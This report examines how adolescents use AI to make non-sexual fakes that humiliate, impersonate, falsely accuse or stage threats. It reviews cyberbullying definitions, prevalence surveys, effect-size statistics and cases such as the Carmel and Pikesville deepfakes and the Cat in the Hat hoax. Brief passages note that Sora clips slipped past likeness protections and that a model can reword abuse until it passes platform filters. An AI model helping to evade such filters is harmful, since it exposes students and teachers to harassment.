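# Non-sexual AI fakes in adolescent bullying, and what cyberbullying research says about responses

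## What cyberbullying is, what AI adds, and how interventions are measured

Cyberbullying is intentional harm done through phones, computers and other digital devices, usually more than once and usually to someone who cannot easily hit back. Researchers have surveyed schoolchildren about it since the early 2000s. Students can now also bully with generative AI, software that produces new text, images, audio or video from a prompt or an example. *When AI Becomes a Weapon of Digital Peer Aggression* (2026), by the Canadian online-safety group The White Hatter, describes fabricated pictures, videos and voices that ridicule or impersonate classmates without involving nudity. Teachers are targets too, according to Banerji's *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared* (2026) in the US newspaper Education Week, which also reports survey data suggesting that many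 educators know little about the risk.

In an invented case that illustrates the definitions, a boy copies a photo of a fourteen-year-old classmate from her public profile and uses an image generator to show her taking money out of a teacher's bag. He posts the picture once, from an anonymous account, in a group chat of thirty people. By evening other students have passed it to most of the year group, and the next morning the deputy head asks the girl to explain herself.

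### Three criteria and one upload

Research on bullying took off in Norway in the 1980s, after several boys killed themselves and people traced the deaths to bullying. That work produced a three-part definition, which *Effectiveness of school‐based programs to reduce bullying perpetration and victimization* (Gaffney, Ttofi and Farrington, 2021) gives as an intention to harm, repetition, and a clear imbalance of power between the bully and the target. Many researchers carried the three parts over to cyberbullying, but they have not settled on one definition. *Umbrella review of meta-analyses on the risk factors, protective factors, consequences* (Kasturiratna, Hartanto and colleagues, 2024), a synthesis of 56 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of other studies), explains why each part fits badly online.

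Intent is hard to judge online because the target can't see the sender's face or hear their tone of voice, and may take as cruelty what the sender thought was funny. The boy in the example will probably say he was joking. He had to choose the theft, the bag and the money, so "I didn't mean anything by it" is less plausible than it would be for a careless comment. But he could have made the same picture for a laugh or to get someone into trouble.

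Repetition is the hardest part of the definition to apply to a single fake, since the boy uploaded one file, once. Kasturiratna and colleagues count a single post as repetitive if others can keep sharing it, because the target suffers again each time without the original sender doing anything more. PACER, a US nonprofit that works on bullying prevention, describes repetition as a pattern, "not just one isolated incident", which on a strict reading excludes the boy's upload. Moreno, in *Definition of cyberbullying*, a research report to the US Department of Justice, uses a definition that also includes acts "highly likely to be repeated", and an image in a teenage group chat plainly meets that test. The broader wording suits fakes better, but under it most of the repeating is done by classmates who didn't make the fake and may not think of themselves as bullies.

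Power is the least clearly defined of the three criteria. In a playground, the stronger or more popular child has it. Online, some researchers looked for it in technical skill, but Kasturiratna and colleagues doubt that skill gives much advantage now that platforms are so easy to use. Image generators reduce that advantage further, because a typed sentence can produce what once took practice with editing software. Anonymity is a better candidate, since a target cannot confront an account without a name and has to prove that something did not happen. The Cyberbullying Research Center's *Summary of Our Cyberbullying Research (2007-2025)* leaves power out of its formal definition, which refers to "willful and repeated harm" through electronic devices.

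Fakes of teachers are also hard to classify as bullying. A teacher has more formal authority than the student who makes the fake, which reverses the usual imbalance of power. The definition in Moreno's report covers only aggression by "another youth or group of youths", which assumes a young target. If a school copies such a definition into its rules, a cloned recording of the principal may not count as bullying.

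Whether cyberbullying is separate from other bullying affects which evidence applies to it. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Understanding Cyberbullying*, Moreno concluded that a shared definition of bullying should include it, because bullies and targets looked much the same online and offline. Kasturiratna and colleagues accept that cyberbullying and traditional bullying correlate strongly but want researchers to study cyberbullying as a distinct phenomenon, partly because anonymity weakens people's sense of responsibility for their actions. If Moreno is right, schools can learn a good deal about online abuse from trials of ordinary anti-bullying programs, but they can learn less if the differences dominate, and less still about AI fakes.

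### Synthetic media, deepfakes and the cases in scope

Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text made or substantially altered with generative AI. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real, identifiable person doing or saying something they did not do or say, whether or not anyone believes it. A fake clip of a boy crying in a nappy can humiliate him even if no one in his class thinks it is real, while a fake picture of a student stealing does harm because people take it for evidence.

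A non-sexual fake is a deepfake, a cloned voice (software imitating a particular person's speech from a recording) or a false account that someone uses against a real person without sexual content. The category includes mockery, impersonation, false evidence of misconduct and staged threats, whether the target is a student or a member of school staff. It excludes sexual deepfakes, which have their own literature and laws, except where a survey or statute counts both kinds together.

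False accounts don't fit neatly into this category because they don't require AI. Researchers listed impersonation as a type of cyberbullying long before image generators existed, and a student can still set up a fake profile with a stolen photo. In a survey by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, 7 percent of children said that someone had at some time made a fake identity or profile of them without permission, but this figure does not separate AI from older methods. With AI, the person running the account can also post photographs that the impersonated student never posed for and voice messages that the student never recorded.

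### How common ordinary cyberbullying is

The highest recent US figures come from the Cyberbullying Research Center, directed by the criminologists Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin. Its *Cyberbullying Rates Continue to Climb* (2025) is based on a survey of about 3,500 students aged 13 to 17. *Cyber Bullying Statistics for 2026* (2026), a compilation by Swif, which sells device-management software to schools, gives the exact number as 3,466 and reports that 58 percent had experienced cyberbullying at some point and 33 percent in the previous 30 days. About 16 percent had cyberbullied someone else in those 30 days. The 30-day rates have more than doubled in a decade, according to *Fast Facts* from ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

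Two public health agencies, both cited by Swif, report much lower numbers. In a 2023 survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), 16 percent of high school students reported electronic bullying in the past year. A World Health Organization (WHO) study published in 2024 covered more than 279,000 young people aged 11, 13 and 15 in 44 countries and regions. About 16 percent of them had experienced cyberbullying, and about 12 percent had cyberbullied others.

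Estimates vary partly because of the recall period, the time a question covers. In Australia, 53 percent of the 10- to 17-year-olds in the eSafety survey had ever experienced cyberbullying, and 38 percent had in the past 12 months. Swif attributes the gap between the Cyberbullying Research Center's lifetime figure and the CDC's lower figure mainly to the recall period. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the center's 30-day figure is twice the CDC's 12-month figure, and a shorter period should produce a lower one.

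The wording of the question affects the figures more. Researchers can ask students whether anyone has cyberbullied them and let each student decide what counts, or they can list specific acts and count every student who has experienced at least one. Lists produce high figures. In Pew Research Center's *Teens and Cyberbullying 2022* (2022), 46 percent of US teenagers had experienced at least one of six behaviors, most commonly offensive name-calling (32 percent). Hinduja and Patchin (2025) listed 18 behaviors, and 87 percent of 2,697 US students reported at least one, according to Florida Atlantic University's *Cyberbullying in Any Form Can Be Traumatizing for Kids*. Adding conditions to the question lowers the figures. Australian children were told to answer yes only if the other person acted "on purpose, because they really wanted to humiliate you", so a girl who cannot tell whether a fake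 was a joke might reasonably answer no. The Cyberbullying Research Center's 2023 questionnaire defined cyberbullying for students as repeated and intentional, so a student targeted by a single fake might leave it out.

Sampling also matters. The center fills quotas for age, race, gender and region until its sample resembles the census on those traits, but it doesn't select students at random, and teenagers who agree to take such surveys may differ from those who don't. Pew's 2018 report *A Majority of Teens Have Experienced Some Form of Cyberbullying* is based on a survey of 743 teenagers from a panel that recruits randomly selected households, so high lifetime rates are not just a product of quota sampling.

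Survey results even differ on whether boys or girls are at greater risk. In the center's 2025 data, boys reported more victimization than girls over 30 days (36.6 versus 28.6 percent), while in the CDC's 2023 survey girls reported more. The results may also differ on the trend. The CDC's rate was nearly unchanged between 2019 (15.7 percent, the figure PACER gives) and 2023 (16 percent), but these figures would not show a rise after 2023.

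Rates vary even more across the wider literature. A 2026 systematic review, *Study of the Relationship Between Cyberbullying and Mental Health in Adolescents*, lists victimization rates from about 2 percent in a Norwegian study to 64 percent in an Italian one, with a median of 19.1 percent. The review treats that median as the best estimate of global prevalence, which is hard to justify because the studies asked different questions. A rate is informative when compared with another from the same questionnaire, so evaluations of a program compare groups of students who answered identical questions.

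### Reading the results of an intervention

Suppose that after a year, 20 percent of students in ordinary schools report victimization, compared with 16 percent in schools that ran a prevention program. The risk ratio is 16 divided by 20, or 0.80, which means students in the program schools were a fifth less likely to report victimization.

The odds ratio instead compares odds, the number of students who report victimization divided by the number who do not. Here the odds are 200/800, or 0.25, without the program and 160/840, or 0.19, with it, so the odds ratio is 0.76. Some researchers invert the ratio so that values above 1 favor the program, which gives 1.31 for the same data. Gaffney and colleagues do this, so their pooled odds ratio of 1.309 for bullying others face to face indicates a reduction.

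An odds ratio is easy to misread as a risk ratio, and the gap between the two grows as the behavior becomes more common. On a long checklist that counts 60 percent of students as victims, the same odds ratio of 0.76 lowers the rate to about 53 percent, a relative fall of 11 percent rather than 20.

Many studies score bullying on a scale instead of sorting students into yes and no. For these, researchers use Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how far students' scores typically spread. By convention 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. To put both kinds of study on one footing, researchers use the conversion

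ln(OR) = d × π/√3

where ln is the natural logarithm and OR the odds ratio. The formula assumes that a continuous amount of bullying lies behind every yes or no, that students say yes once they pass some threshold, and that the amounts follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose standard deviation is π/√3, or about 1.81, times its scale. Shifting the whole curve by d standard deviations then changes the log odds of passing the threshold by 1.81 × d. In the example, ln(1.31) is 0.27, and dividing by 1.81 gives a d of about 0.15. So a d that sounds negligible can correspond to 40 fewer victims in every 1,000 students.

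All of these are estimates, and a 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data. More exactly, if researchers repeated a study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true effect. An odds ratio or risk ratio whose interval includes 1, or a d whose interval includes 0, is compatible with no effect. Gaffney and colleagues report an estimate of 1.309 with an interval from 1.24 to 1.38, which excludes 1.

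Study design determines how confidently researchers can attribute a difference to the program. The strongest design in this field is the cluster-randomized trial, in which researchers randomly assign whole schools or classes. Assigning individual students would make little sense, since a program that changes how a class treats a forwarded fake affects everyone in the chat. Cluster trials are less precise, however, because students in the same school resemble each other, so each extra student adds less information than an independent one would. With 20 schools of 100 students each, and 2 percent of the variation in victimization lying between schools, the 2,000 students provide about as much information as 670 independent ones. An analysis that ignores this clustering will produce confidence intervals that are too narrow, and Gaffney and colleagues corrected every effect size for it.

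Intention-to-treat analysis keeps each school in the group it was randomly assigned to, even if its teachers never taught the lessons. Dropping those schools would make the program look more effective than it is, because schools that deliver all of it probably differ from the rest in other ways, such as having calmer corridors or a more enthusiastic head teacher. The analysis therefore estimates the effect of introducing the program under real conditions, which is what a ministry would want to know.

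Laws and phone bans are difficult to assign at random, so researchers often use difference-in-differences. They take the change over time in places that adopted the measure and subtract the change in places that did not. If victimization rose from 20 to 21 percent in a state with a new law and from 20 to 24 percent in its neighbors, the estimated effect is a reduction of 3 percentage points, even though victimization rose in both groups. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. Researchers can make this assumption more credible by checking whether the groups followed similar trends in earlier years, but they cannot prove it.

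Nearly all of these studies rely on students' self-reports. Gaffney and colleagues caution that a program may change how students report bullying without changing the behavior. Students also can't report fakes they haven't heard about.

The searches for that review ended in December 2016, before students could make a picture like the one of the theft by typing a request, and it covers only face-to-face bullying. How far such evidence applies to fakes depends partly on the stage at which a measure acts. When someone makes a fake, only the AI tool's refusals and the student's own scruples can prevent it. When someone posts it, the platform may first show a message asking whether they are sure. Classmates then spread it or decline to, and the platform may or may not notice. The school, the parents, the platform and sometimes the police respond last, when the girl in the example is already in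 the deputy head's office.

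## How students make fakes to humiliate, impersonate and threaten

Some fakes, like the picture of the girl with her hand in a teacher's bag, work only if somebody believes them, while others only have to be funny. Non-sexual fakes can be sorted into four forms by the reaction their makers want. Humiliation fakes show the target in a degrading or ridiculous scene to make people laugh. Impersonation lets a student speak as someone else by opening an account in that person's name, cloning their voice or inventing messages from them. False evidence shows the target breaking a rule or saying something unforgivable, so that other people will blame them. Fake threats show violence or an emergency that a school has to respond to.

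The forms overlap. In 2023, students in Carmel, New York, made a fake video that portrayed a principal as racist and included a threat to shoot children.

Sameer Hinduja sorted the likely harms of generative AI differently in a list for the Cyberbullying Research Center, which he co-directs. His eight groups are harassment and cyberbullying, hate speech, deepfakes, catfishing (posing as an invented person to win someone's trust), sextortion (blackmail over intimate images), doxing (publishing someone's private details), dogpiling and report brigading, and identity theft. In dogpiling, many accounts flood one person with abuse. In report brigading, they file false complaints so that the platform will ban the target. Hinduja's groups mostly follow the method of attack and include adult crime, so one group, deepfakes, covers most of what students have done with pictures and voices. The list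 is more useful for text and for large volumes of abuse, which the four forms cover badly. It is mostly a forecast, because Hinduja wrote it in 2023, when few cases existed. He said then that he had not yet seen a news story about AI-driven dogpiling.

### Humiliation

Students mocked teachers and each other with pictures long before AI. In *How Schools Across America Are Struggling With AI Deepfakes*, Gifford (2024) recalls pranks from thirty-odd years ago, such as alien ears drawn on a science teacher and a friend's face printed on a scaly four-legged body. Photo-editing software made such pictures more convincing, and students still use it. In 2023, a student allegedly used Photoshop to paste a teacher's face onto someone else's body, posted the suggestive image on Instagram and tagged classmates, according to 404 Media's *Schools Are Failing to Protect Students From Non-Consensual Deepfakes,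 Report Shows*. But convincing edits take practice, and the result is a still image.

When deepfakes first appeared, around 2015, making a person appear to move took hundreds or thousands of photos, so the people at risk were famous. Hany Farid, a digital forensics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, that anyone with a single image online is now exposed, "Which for young people is, well, everybody."

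Consumer apps removed most of the remaining work of making a fake. On September 30, 2025, OpenAI released Sora, an app that turned typed descriptions or photos into short videos. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that within a day users were putting friends into outlandish scenes and making them sing, dance or fly, and that some clips got past the protections against unauthorized use of a person's likeness. In the student newspaper article *Sora AI sparks questions about the future of content creation* (The Lancer Link, 2025), a high school junior said he had made "a lot of humiliating videos to embarrass my siblings or friends." OpenAI's rules forbade harassment, but such rules are hard to apply because a video that teases a willing brother can look the same as one that torments a classmate. OpenAI closed the app on April 26, 2026, according to *Open AI shuts down Sora AI* in Rampage,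 another student newspaper, but students had other tools by then.

Some students run "slander pages", anonymous TikTok and Instagram accounts devoted to ridiculing a school's staff. Wired magazine found students using apps such as Viggle AI to insert a teacher's photo into a video or make the face lip-sync, according to Landymore's *Teens Are Using AI to Create “Slander” Videos of Their Teachers*. One video, since removed, put a teacher's face on a person twitching in a bathroom, with a caption about fentanyl. Another, which got more than 107,000 likes, showed the superintendent of a Texas school district singing a love song with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu.

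Most of the people who liked that clip had presumably never heard of the superintendent. An older caricature passed around a classroom reached people who knew the teacher and could judge how unfair it was, whereas a slander page reaches strangers who know only the joke. The student behind the Texas page called his videos satire and told Wired he didn't want anyone to stalk or dox the teachers. He also wanted the page to grow "as big as possible", and one of his videos labeled a teacher a "predator". Nobody will mistake the Netanyahu duet for a real recording, but a stranger has no way to check the word "predator", and a viewer who laughs at the clip may still half remember the accusation. The school district promised discipline and possible legal action.

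The pictures used to make fakes often come from the school itself. In the first quarter of 2026, over 100 complaints reached eSafety about unnamed account holders who went after a school or the people working there. Almost all involved pictures taken from school websites or social media pages. Some accounts posted AI dance videos and face swaps, while others posted only memes made from staff photos, or invented stories. People often suspected that current or former students ran the accounts.

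News coverage of this form is mostly about teachers, probably because slander pages are public and school districts comment on them. A clip of a classmate is more likely to stay in a private group chat, where reporters don't see it. The junior's remark about his siblings and friends suggests that much everyday use looks like this, and that some of it is affectionate or at least mutual. Whether a video counts as bullying depends on how the person in it feels, which viewers can't tell from the video.

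### Impersonation

No one has reported any use of AI in the largest documented case of students impersonating teachers. In early 2024, some seventh and eighth graders at Great Valley Middle School in Malvern, Pennsylvania, which has about 1,100 students, opened at least 22 TikTok accounts in their teachers' names. Michigan Public's *A school district in Pa. says students made fake TikTok accounts* (2024), a report by the US radio network NPR that draws on the New York Times, says the students copied real photos from the school's website and the teachers' own social media pages and wrote messages on top. One account used a Spanish teacher's picture of herself at the beach with her husband and children, with a Spanish caption that made her appear to say she liked touching children.

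About 20 teachers, roughly a quarter of the staff, had such accounts made in their names. Some educators noticed the accounts as early as February, and in March the president of the teachers' union told the school board that the posts were pornographic, racist and homophobic. According to Swift in *Pennsylvania school teachers impersonated on TikTok in 1st known group attack*, hundreds of students viewed, followed or commented on the accounts, and some looked at them on campus during the school day.

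The district suspended several students, held an assembly for eighth graders and took the teachers' photos off its website. TikTok found that some accounts were already gone and removed others, because it bans impersonation that users don't label as parody or fan content. The superintendent said that free-speech rights protected part of what the students had done, mostly outside school, and that more accounts had appeared over the summer (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Why can’t school leaders stop Malvern kids from making fake teacher TikTok*, 2024). At a board meeting on July 15, parents and the head of the teachers' union disputed his explanation for the limited punishment (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). At least two students apologized in online videos, calling the accounts a harmless joke that people had blown out of proportion (Axios, *TikTok scandal engulfs middle school in Philadelphia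 suburb*, 2024). Some teachers told the Times they now questioned their decision to become teachers.

Great Valley is a useful baseline for judging what AI adds to impersonation. The students needed only a phone, a photo and a caption, all free. The fakes were crude but still caused a good deal of misery, partly because there were so many and partly because a post under a teacher's name and face attributes the words to her even when readers suspect a student wrote them. AI does little to make opening a false account easier, but it widens the range of what a student can post there.

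The biggest thing AI adds is voice cloning. Students could always imitate the principal, but few could fool a parent. Software can now speak any script in a person's voice from a short recording, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. The Wall Street Journal article puts the length needed at about ten seconds, while Melissa Shindel, a Maryland principal, said in 2024 that under two minutes could be enough. Shindel told a colleague to stop sending recorded voice messages to her students. Most teenagers would find similar advice hard to follow because they often send each other voice messages.

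### Insults and messages written by a language model

Impersonators also fake text. Students forged screenshots of chats long before AI, usually by changing the words in a real conversation, but it was hard to make the words sound right. A friend would notice that the girl in the example never uses full stops, or that she'd never say "regarding". Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are good at imitating style, so a forged chat in which she confesses to the theft could now use her own slang and spelling. That would make it harder for her to disown.

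Hinduja expects AI models to change ordinary abuse as well. Writing cruel messages used to take time and some creativity, which limited how many a target received, but software can produce them continuously. It can also read a target's posts and work in recent events, places and private details, which Hinduja says might once have taken days or weeks and now takes minutes. He adds that a model can keep rewording a message until it gets past a platform's automatic filters.

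Much of this may matter little in a school. Students can think of insults without AI, and a classmate already knows where the target lives, whom she likes and what she is ashamed of, so an AI-compiled dossier is more useful to a stranger. Volume matters more, because one bully could simulate a crowd. A girl who gets forty hostile messages from forty accounts can't tell that one person sent them.

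Evidence of students doing any of this is scarce, but that may be a poor guide to how often it happens, because some uses of AI are hard to detect. People can recognize a fake video of a principal when the lips don't match the words, or when the principal can show that he was somewhere else. But a cruel message drafted by a chatbot looks like any other, so neither the target nor the school has much reason to ask whether a chatbot wrote it.

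### False evidence

When someone accuses a student or a teacher, a recording usually settles the matter, whereas a school can reasonably doubt rumors, anonymous notes and screenshots. As Shindel says in *Deepfakes Expose Public School Employees to New Threats* (Banerji, 2024), "You believe what you see or hear, over what you read." Sergio Alexander, a doctoral student at TCU, a university in Texas, similarly argues that deepfake videos differ from spoken or written bullying among students because they appear to prove that the target did something embarrassing or illegal.

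The maker of a fake needs the target's face or voice and an accusation that people are ready to believe. It helps if an institution can't be seen to ignore the accusation. In two US cases a year apart, the accusation was racism by a principal.

Three students at Carmel High School, north of New York City, made the first in February 2023. According to VICE News, their videos appeared to show the principal of a nearby middle school shouting racist slurs, saying that Black students should go back to Africa and threatening to bring a machine gun to school. Another appeared to show a member of the county sheriff's office invoking the Ku Klux Klan. The students posted the videos on TikTok, and copies then spread from phone to phone. Abigail Lyons, a parent, told Gifford that a coworker showed her a text message containing seven of them. "It looked so real," she said. When the two women watched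 again, they noticed that the lips and body language didn't quite match the sound.

People first reported the videos to the school authorities on February 12. Three days later the school board announced that they were AI fakes, and investigators traced them to the students' accounts. This refuted the accusation against the principal within days, but parents were far angrier about the threat of a shooting. The board's statement mentioned "fake, inappropriate videos" without describing what was in them, and VICE News found that most parents had never seen the full clips and didn't know they threatened Black children. Lyons, however, recalled that most parents had seen or heard about the videos before the school acknowledged them. Both accounts could be true, since a parent could easily have heard about a racist deepfake without knowing about the machine gun.

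The district kept its schools open and added no security. Parents planned to sue, and the superintendent promised better communication and an anonymous reporting system. The district disciplined the students under its code of conduct, but nobody charged them. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, they had allegedly broken no law. More than a year and a half later, lockdowns and drills still frightened Lyons's daughter.

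The second case lasted much longer. On January 17, 2024, an audio clip began circulating in which Eric Eiswert, principal of Pikesville High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, seemed to complain about Black students' test-taking abilities and disparage Jewish people. An adult, the school's athletic director Dazhon Darien, made the clip. Eiswert had been investigating $1,900 of school money that Darien had allegedly paid to his roommate, and had told Darien the school would not renew his contract.

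Users shared the clip more than 27,000 times, and it appeared on a Baltimore crime page on Instagram that had 261,000 followers in 2025 (Segelbaum and Griffin, 2025, *‘Life will never be the same’*). Angry callers flooded the school, people threatened Eiswert and his family, and police patrolled his home. The district put him on leave from January to April. Baltimore television station WMAR reported that he had told detectives from the start that the clip was AI and that he believed Darien had made it. The association representing school administrators also said so from the first day. It hired AI experts, had Eiswert take a polygraph test, and gave the results to the police.

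Police charged Darien on April 25, more than three months after the clip appeared. Investigators had linked him to it through the school's computer access logs, according to a technology specialist quoted by Gifford. The tool he used is still unclear, although the Baltimore Banner reported that he had searched for OpenAI's tools on the school's network. In April 2025 he entered an Alford plea to one misdemeanor count of disturbing school operations, accepting that the prosecution had enough evidence to convict him without admitting guilt. The judge sentenced him to four months in jail. Eiswert now runs another school and has sued the district over hiring Darien.

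It took three days to expose the Carmel video as a fake and three months to expose the Pikesville recording, probably partly because one was video and the other audio. Viewers can watch the mouth in a video, but listeners have nothing to watch, and they expect a supposedly secret recording to sound muffled. The Carmel video was also so extreme that many people must have doubted it, while the Pikesville script was closer to what listeners could imagine a weary principal saying in private. This is a guess based on one case of each kind, and Darien, unlike a student, had an adult's grievance and an insider's sense of what would sound plausible. Students could get the technology he used just as easily.

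Anna Voyce, principal of a small school in Waikato, New Zealand, described TikTok videos in which students animated the mouth and expression in a photo of her, "so it was believable", and made her seem to speak badly of other people. Cook reported her account alongside sexual cases in *Students use AI to make pornographic images of teachers*. Hinduja describes a case outside schools that combined false evidence with doxing. Harassers cloned the voices of voice actors and used the clones to read out the actors' home addresses along with racist and homophobic slurs, to provoke violence against them.

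A fourteen-year-old accused because of a fake has less help than Eiswert had, because she has no equivalent of the administrators' association that paid for his experts. One advantage is that her school knows her and can ask the teacher whether any money is missing.

### Fake threats

A fake threat is the easiest kind of fake to use successfully because it doesn't need to convince anyone. A principal who thinks a threat has a 2 percent chance of being real will still call the police. For the same reason, students could make effective threats without AI. On March 24, 2023, a 16-year-old in Shelby Township, Michigan, allegedly downloaded a photo of a person holding a gun, added a threatening phrase and sent it to other students at lunch through AirDrop, the iPhone's file-sharing feature. Szymanski (2023), in *Prosecutor charges Eisenhower High School student with threat of terrorism*, reported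 two charges, each punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

A typed threat can get a stronger response than a deepfake. Weeks after the Carmel videos, a student in Mahopac, five miles away, wrote in a Snapchat group that he was going to shoot up the school. Police decided the threat wasn't credible, but the sheriff's office still sent additional officers to the middle school the next day, while the Carmel schools got no additional officers. Officials treated the videos as an offensive fake of a principal and the Mahopac message as a student saying he would kill people. The technology seems to have mattered less than who appeared to be speaking.

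Students can use AI to make someone else appear to be speaking. According to WGRD, a local radio station, students in Kingston, Michigan, used AI software and a classmate's photo to make a threat against the high school that appeared on Snapchat on Sunday, October 19, 2025. Police increased their presence at the schools on Monday. That day, the superintendent wrote to parents that the threat was not real, a conclusion based partly on interviews with the suspects, according to Sanilac Broadcasting's *Investigation determines threat against Kingston Community Schools as fake, AI-generated*. CBS News' *Threat made against Michigan school was generated using AI, officials say* reported that the school removed the students involved and that police sent the case to the county sheriff's office for review of possible charges.

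Officials didn't publish what the Snapchat post showed because the investigation was still open. If it showed the classmate making the threat, it was also a false accusation, and armed officers might have gone to that student's house before anyone interviewed the people who made it. The Shelby Township photo didn't put anyone at the school at that risk because it showed a stranger from the internet.

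Students can also use synthetic voices to make threats. On September 12, 2024, two voicemails threatened to bomb Barry Tatum Academy in Lebanon, Tennessee. Staff and students evacuated while officers and dogs searched the campus, and found nothing. Investigators concluded that the voices appeared to be AI-generated and traced the messages to a student at the school, according to Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Tennessee student arrested for allegedly making AI-generated bomb threats*. Students have phoned in bomb threats for decades. A synthetic voice removes the risk that a secretary will recognize the caller, but the messages can still be traced. In August 2026 a high school in Georgia also received an AI-generated bomb threat, and dogs cleared its football stadium, according to Gainesville Times' *Cherokee Bluff High students back in school after AI-generated bomb threat*.

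People can use AI video to stage an emergency. Realistic police body-camera footage was among the first things users made with Sora in 2025. The clearest example in schools came at the end of August 2026, when images and videos of a sinister Cat in the Hat, the Dr. Seuss character, spread across the United States. *What to know about the viral 'Cat in the Hat' trend* (Braun-Silva, 2026) describes clips in which the Cat lurks outside homes and schools at night, as if filmed by a security camera. Some were made with AI. Others were edited videos or real people in costume, according to *Viral Cat in the Hat AI trend sparks safety warnings for schools* (FOX 5 DC, 2026), which also reported captions with false claims of violence.

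The Cat in the Hat videos only have to make parents wonder whether a man in a costume might turn up, and for that they have to look local. FOX 4's *Viral ‘Cat in the Hat’ trend sparks school safety concerns in Texas* quotes authorities who said children were editing, recreating and reposting the videos so that the character seemed to be near their own school. Older hoaxes of this kind, such as the creepy clown sightings of 2016, depended on somebody owning a costume or on a rumor with a bad photo. With AI, one idea could produce hundreds of local versions in a week, and each child had to change only the street or the caption.

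The trend turned into bullying when posts began to name people. Some listed names or said the character was "coming for" particular students. In Grand Junction, Colorado, police learned on a Friday of a post saying that someone dressed as the Cat would appear at a middle school. They put extra officers at two schools, found no credible threat and the following Monday arrested a 14-year-old on suspicion of harassment and interference with a school. Police in Berwick, Louisiana, arrested four juveniles on charges ranging from terrorizing to cyberbullying, according to WBRZ's *Law enforcement warns of viral 'Cat in the Hat' social media trend* (2026). A Florida teenager was arrested after threats against students at a Kentucky high school, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Viral 'Cat in the Hat' trend prompts warning from Georgia police*. By early September, police across the country had arrested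 more than ten juveniles.

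## How common non-sexual fakes are in schools

No published survey seems to have asked a random sample of students whether anyone has used AI to make a non-sexual fake of them. The available figures come from questions that don't mention AI, surveys about fakes people have heard of, and counts of complaints and news stories. They range from 3 to 40 percent, mostly because they measure different things.

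### Students who say someone faked them

The best figure for how many children are targeted comes from eSafety's *How common is cyberbullying among children in Australia?*, which reports a nationally representative survey of 3,454 children aged 10 to 17, run from December 2024 to February 2025. Seven percent said that someone had at some time made humiliating or hurtful fake photos or videos of them and shared them online. Three percent, equivalent to 30 students in a school of 1,000, said it had happened in the past 12 months. The past-year figure for fake identities or profiles was 4 percent. Some children probably reported both, so the share who experienced either in the past year is between 4 and 7 percent.

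The question about photos and videos mentions neither AI nor sex, so it covers sexual deepfakes as well as pictures made without AI, such as a classmate's head pasted onto a pig with a free phone editor. It doesn't cover cloned voices or forged chats. The figure also leaves out fakes that children never heard about or didn't think were meant to humiliate them. Three percent is therefore probably too high for non-sexual AI pictures in 2024 and too low for non-sexual fakes of every kind, though nobody can say by how much. The survey also ended seven months before OpenAI launched its Sora video app in September 2025.

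In a New Zealand survey, 3 percent of respondents also said a deepfake had happened to them, and 7 percent said it had happened to someone they knew. The figures come from *Generative AI And Young People In Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), a survey of 1,202 people aged 13 to 24, nearly all under 18, by two partner groups and Netsafe, which takes reports of online harm from the public. The question was about apps that create deepfakes or edited intimate images, so many respondents were probably thinking of "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photos into fake nudes. Respondents chose to take part, and 70 percent were female. Netsafe and its partners warn against treating the results as national rates.

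### Students who have heard of a fake

Far more students have heard of a fake than say they were the subject of one. The US figures come from *Survey Research on Student, Teacher, and Parent Experiences* (2024) by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a nonprofit that works on civil rights in the digital age. The survey covers 1,316 students in grades 9 to 12, along with 1,006 teachers and 1,028 parents of students in grades 6 to 12, who answered online between June and August 2024. CDT asked whether, in the 2023–24 school year, they had heard of anyone sharing a deepfake of a person associated with their school, and let them choose more than one type of deepfake.

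| Had heard of | Students | Teachers | Parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any deepfake | 40% | 29% | 17% |
| One that was not offensive or damaging | 18% | 12% | 6% |
| An offensive or damaging one, not sexual | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| A sexual one | 15% | 11% | 7% |

Readers often misread the 40 percent figure. 404 Media, for example, reported that 40 percent of students knew of an "explicit" deepfake, which is more than two and a half times the actual share.

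The figure to use for non-sexual fakes in bullying is the 18 percent of students who had heard of an offensive or damaging fake without sexual content. CDT's examples for this type were racist statements and criminal acts, so it fits the Carmel videos and the invented picture of the girl stealing from a teacher's bag. Subtracting the 15 percent who had heard of a sexual deepfake from the 40 percent who had heard of any deepfake gives a different group, the 25 percent who had heard of a deepfake but not of a sexual one. Some of them knew only of harmless fakes, such as a willing friend dancing on the moon, and the group leaves out students who had heard of both sexual and non-sexual fakes.

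A survey that asked only about sexual deepfakes would miss some of the students who have heard of harmful ones. At most 18 percent of students had heard only of harmless fakes, which leaves at least 22 percent who had heard of a harmful one. Since 15 percent had heard of a sexual one, at least 7 percent had heard only of harmful fakes that weren't sexual. That is about a third of the students who had heard of any harmful fake, and it would be just over half if no student had heard of both kinds. CDT's *In Deep Trouble* (2024), a report on the same survey, describes the vast majority of deepfakes online as sexually explicit. This may be true of the internet as a whole, but it isn't true of the deepfakes students hear about at school.

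None of these percentages is a victimization rate. Suppose 18 of 100 high schools, each with 1,000 students, have one fake apiece, and every student in those 18 schools hears about it. 18 percent of students would answer yes, although only 18 in 100,000 were targets. If each fake reached only a small group of friends, the same 18 percent would imply thousands of targets. CDT's data don't show which situation is closer to reality. They also don't show whether the non-sexual fakes were mostly of classmates or of teachers, because the published follow-up questions about who shared the fake and who was in it cover only sexual deepfakes.

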